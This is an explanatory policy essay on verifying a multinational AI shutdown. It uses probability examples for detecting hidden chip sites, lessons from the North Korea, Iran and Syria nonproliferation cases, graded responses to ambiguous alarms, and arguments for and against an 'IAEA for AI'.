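For undeclared sites, a verifier can start with an estimate of how likely hidden use is and revise it after each search. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is secretly running models. It searches, with a 60% chance of finding a site if one exists, and finds nothing.

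In 100 such cases, 20 rivals would be cheating and 80 would be honest. The search would miss 8 of the cheaters, so it would find nothing in 88 cases: those 8 and the 80 honest ones. When the search finds nothing, the chance of hidden use therefore falls from 20% to 8 in 88, or about 9%.

Two more searches, which would find a site 50% and 30% of the time, also find nothing. If all three are independent, the chance falls to about 3.4%:

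(0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.034

But the searches may not be independent. Satellite pictures and power records, for example, could both miss a site of 100 chips because it is small. In the table, each search's overall success rate is unchanged, but some hidden sites are assumed to be too small for any of the three to find.

| Searches that found nothing | Fully independent | A quarter of hidden sites too small for any search | 40% too small |
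|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The 60% search | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| The 60% and 50% searches | 4.8% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| All three | 3.4% | 6.5% | 9.1% |

In the last column, the additional searches achieve nothing because the 60% search would already have found every site large enough to find. In the middle column, no number of similar searches could bring the chance below 5.9%. A verifier would do better to add a method that fails for different reasons, such as interviews with the technicians who install chips. Against a site of 100 chips, several of the six methods Baker and colleagues describe could fail together.

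The result also depends on the starting estimate. After three independent searches, a government that began at 50% would still put the chance of hidden use at 12%, while one that began at 5% would put it below 1%. The two governments could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to trust the shutdown.

### Three inspections a year or seven

Neither calculation settles how much doubt a government should accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Suppose that instruments recorded 30 suspicious tremors a year (the real number was disputed) and that one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three inspections would have a 10% chance of catching the test and seven would have a 23% chance. If five of the tremors were secret tests, the chances of catching at least one would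 be 43% and 76%.

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but the figures do not show that seven are enough. Whether they are enough depends on how much damage one missed test would do, how much the risk of exposure would deter the other side, and what other military secrets the inspectors might learn. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on five inspections might not have saved the ban.

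Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how supporters and opponents of a test ban both used a real technical uncertainty. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed that this would be easy and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out an agreement. Supporters stressed how hard such a cavity would be to build and what the cheater would risk if caught. The science limited what either side could plausibly claim, but did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

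Opponents of an AI shutdown could use the same tactic. If inspectors learned to find 1,000 hidden chips, a critic could demand that they find 100, and then ten. Governments could limit this by agreeing beforehand on the size of violation inspectors must be able to find, how likely they must be to find it and how quickly, such as a 90% chance of finding 1,000 hidden chips within 30 days. This standard would still be a political choice, but critics would have to argue openly for changing it.

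### From first evidence to penalty

| Case | First evidence | Formal finding | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992: samples contradict its declaration | 1 April 1993 | October 1994: freeze in return for oil and reactors; October 2006: UN sanctions |
| Iran, first case | August 2002: exiles describe Natanz | 24 September 2005 | 23 December 2006: UN sanctions |
| Iran, second case | 2019: failures to cooperate begin | 12 June 2025 | September 2025: earlier sanctions return; September 2026: report to the Security Council |
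| Syria, chemical weapons | Early 2014: reports of new attacks | July 2020 | April 2021: loss of voting rights in the OPCW |

The formal finding against North Korea came within a year because the laboratory results contradicted what the government had said. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated the freeze at Yongbyon. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the finding.

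**Iran from 2002 to 2006.** The IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had repeatedly breached its safeguards obligations. The agency's board criticised the breaches but did not formally declare noncompliance, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of enrichment. The board declared noncompliance in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium, and reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. In July the Council ordered Iran to stop enrichment. Iran refused, and the Council imposed the first sanctions in December, more than four years after the exiles' press conference.

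According to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), the sanctions did not end enrichment, but they contributed to the negotiations that produced the 2015 deal. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it two years later.

**Iran since 2019.** In June 2025 the board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared places where inspectors had found uranium traces. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal returned that September through "snapback", a procedure that restored them 30 days after a participant in the deal complained, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

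Reporting Iran to the Security Council took longer. A year after the finding, the IAEA board was still considering when to do it, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 9 September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), this was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, and new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

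Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the revived sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members had voted for it. Russia said the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025 and the meeting had no legal basis (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). The Council discussed the board's report in October, again over Russian and Chinese objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from PressTV, part of Iran's state broadcaster. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran has offered to accept inspections again, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

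**Syria.** The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible, and a year later the team blamed Syrian forces for some of the attacks. Russia vetoed an extension in November 2017, and the team's mandate ended that day. In June 2018 member states voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify the attackers. The staff published their first report in April 2020. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites used for the attacks. Syria did not comply, and member states suspended its voting rights in April 2021, seven years after reports of new attacks began.

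In these cases, governments often delayed action after the inspectors produced strong evidence. Some still hoped for a negotiated solution and others were protecting an ally, so better sensors would have done little to prevent the delays.

### What AI developers could do in the same time

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months of 2026. In the first Iranian case, it took six times as long, about three years, to get from the exiles' press conference to a formal finding.

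On the cautious figures used earlier for the threshold, 100 hidden chips could do about a million days of human work in those 37 months. The owner could use the results to build a better model, which would do more work on the same chips. Later sanctions could not take that knowledge away. North Korea's plutonium, by contrast, had to go through further steps before it became a bomb, and other governments could try to interrupt those steps.

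Restoring the sanctions on Iran took three and a half months from the finding, much less time than imposing them had taken in 2006. This speed was possible only because negotiators had agreed on the procedure ten years earlier, and it would still be slow for AI. An AI agreement would need to produce a first response within days, before anyone had established all the facts.

These delays apply to disputes between states. A government that catches a company breaking domestic law can cut off its power, seize its chips or take it to court without involving the Security Council.

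### Responding to ambiguous evidence

The evidence for a hidden AI site will often be weak at first. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. The verifier's monitoring has a 60% chance of raising an alarm if the state is cheating and a 5% chance if it is not. After one alarm, the chance of cheating is about 39%, so the state is still more likely to be honest. After a second, independent alarm of the same quality, the chance rises to about 88%. The verifier should therefore respond to the first alarm in a way that does little harm if the alarm is false.

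Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings. The table applies these responses to a shutdown and adds a sixth, in which the other side restarts some of its own models.

| Response | In an AI shutdown | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | The owner answers within hours, and the verifier compares the answer with outside records | The owner of a small site can remove the chips |
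| Investigate one place closely | Inspectors check more racks and interview more staff there | Takes inspectors away from other sites |
| Use more intrusive checks | Named experts read logs or code themselves | Exposes secrets |
| Demand a precautionary pause | The owner turns off the chips that an exemption had allowed | Stops lawful work and does not affect a hidden site |
| Impose a partial penalty | The owner loses some exempted chips for a few months | May punish an honest owner |
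| Restart in response | The other side turns on about as many chips as it suspects | A false alarm can end the shutdown |

A standing commission could handle the requests for explanation. Baker and colleagues cite researchers on earlier arms control who consider regular consultation between the parties perhaps the most important form of cooperation. For more intrusive checks, they suggest starting with the inspected party's own employees and letting outsiders see the code only if doubts remain.

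A precautionary pause is more useful when many chips are running legally, because after a total shutdown there is nothing left to pause at the declared sites. Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous for a full penalty. Imposing a partial penalty for each violation makes that strategy less attractive.

A big advantage of a matching restart is that it needs no vote in the Security Council. If a rival knew that secret use would quickly lead the other side to restart, it would have less to gain from cheating. But if the alarm was false, the wrongly accused state would see its rival running models and might restart its own, so both would be doing what the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could also use a weak alarm as an excuse.

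A matching restart would be safer with strict limits. For example, a state that suspected 1,000 hidden chips could announce that it would run 1,000 of its own for 30 days, at a site with inspectors present, and then switch them off unless the evidence had become stronger. It should restart them only after two independent signals, or after the other side refuses to let inspectors in. Before that, it could reconnect the power without running a model, which would make any later restart faster and give the other side a reason to explain itself. None of this would help if the shutdown was meant to avoid a danger from the models themselves, because running more models would add to that danger.

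Refusals need a separate rule, because a state can keep the evidence ambiguous by denying inspectors access. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, if the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, its board can report Iran to the Security Council without proving diversion. The board used this wording about Iran in June 2026. An AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal as a violation in itself, with a fixed deadline and a response that members had agreed on in advance.

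The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves more to its members' judgment because, as Trapp and Tang explain, it does not match particular violations to particular penalties. Members consider how willing the state is to correct the problem and how much the violation harms the treaty. This is fair to a state that has made an honest mistake, but it can lead to years of argument. Daley proposes that the parties to an AI agreement decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach. He suggests graduated consequences, beginning with measures such as closer inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets.

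### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

Several scholars and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. Wasil supports independent verification but doubts that governments should copy the agency as it is. He notes that the IAEA's creation depended on broad agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, and he saw no such agreement about AI in 2024.

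The record gives good reasons to want such a body. In North Korea and Syria, IAEA inspectors disproved or seriously weakened official accounts that other states could not easily have tested on their own. An international team can also question a state's account without asking everyone to trust American or Chinese intelligence. When a state is honest, as South Africa was, the agency can reassure that state's neighbours in a way the state cannot.

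But the IAEA cannot punish violators itself and depends on the Security Council and individual governments to do so. Wasil argues that the Iranian and Syrian cases show how much the outcome depends on the great powers. This is a bigger problem for AI, because China and the United States could each veto Security Council action against themselves. The agency has never had to enforce the nuclear weapons ban on either country, since both are exempt from it. Wasil also cites the American withdrawal from the Iran deal to show that a major power can change its mind about an agreement.

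Building an agency also takes time. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 but did not adopt the model Additional Protocol until 40 years later. Wasil responds that an AI agreement could be temporary, since its purpose could be to gain time for safety research. Even a temporary agreement would need inspectors from its first day.

On balance, an AI inspectorate would be worth having, and its job should be to establish facts quickly. It should send its findings to every member at the same time and state how large a violation it could have missed. The first, mild responses should begin without a vote by members. Stronger measures could follow the snapback model, taking effect after a fixed period unless a large majority voted to stop them. China and the United States might well reject that, and without their consent the inspectorate could do little more than publish its findings.
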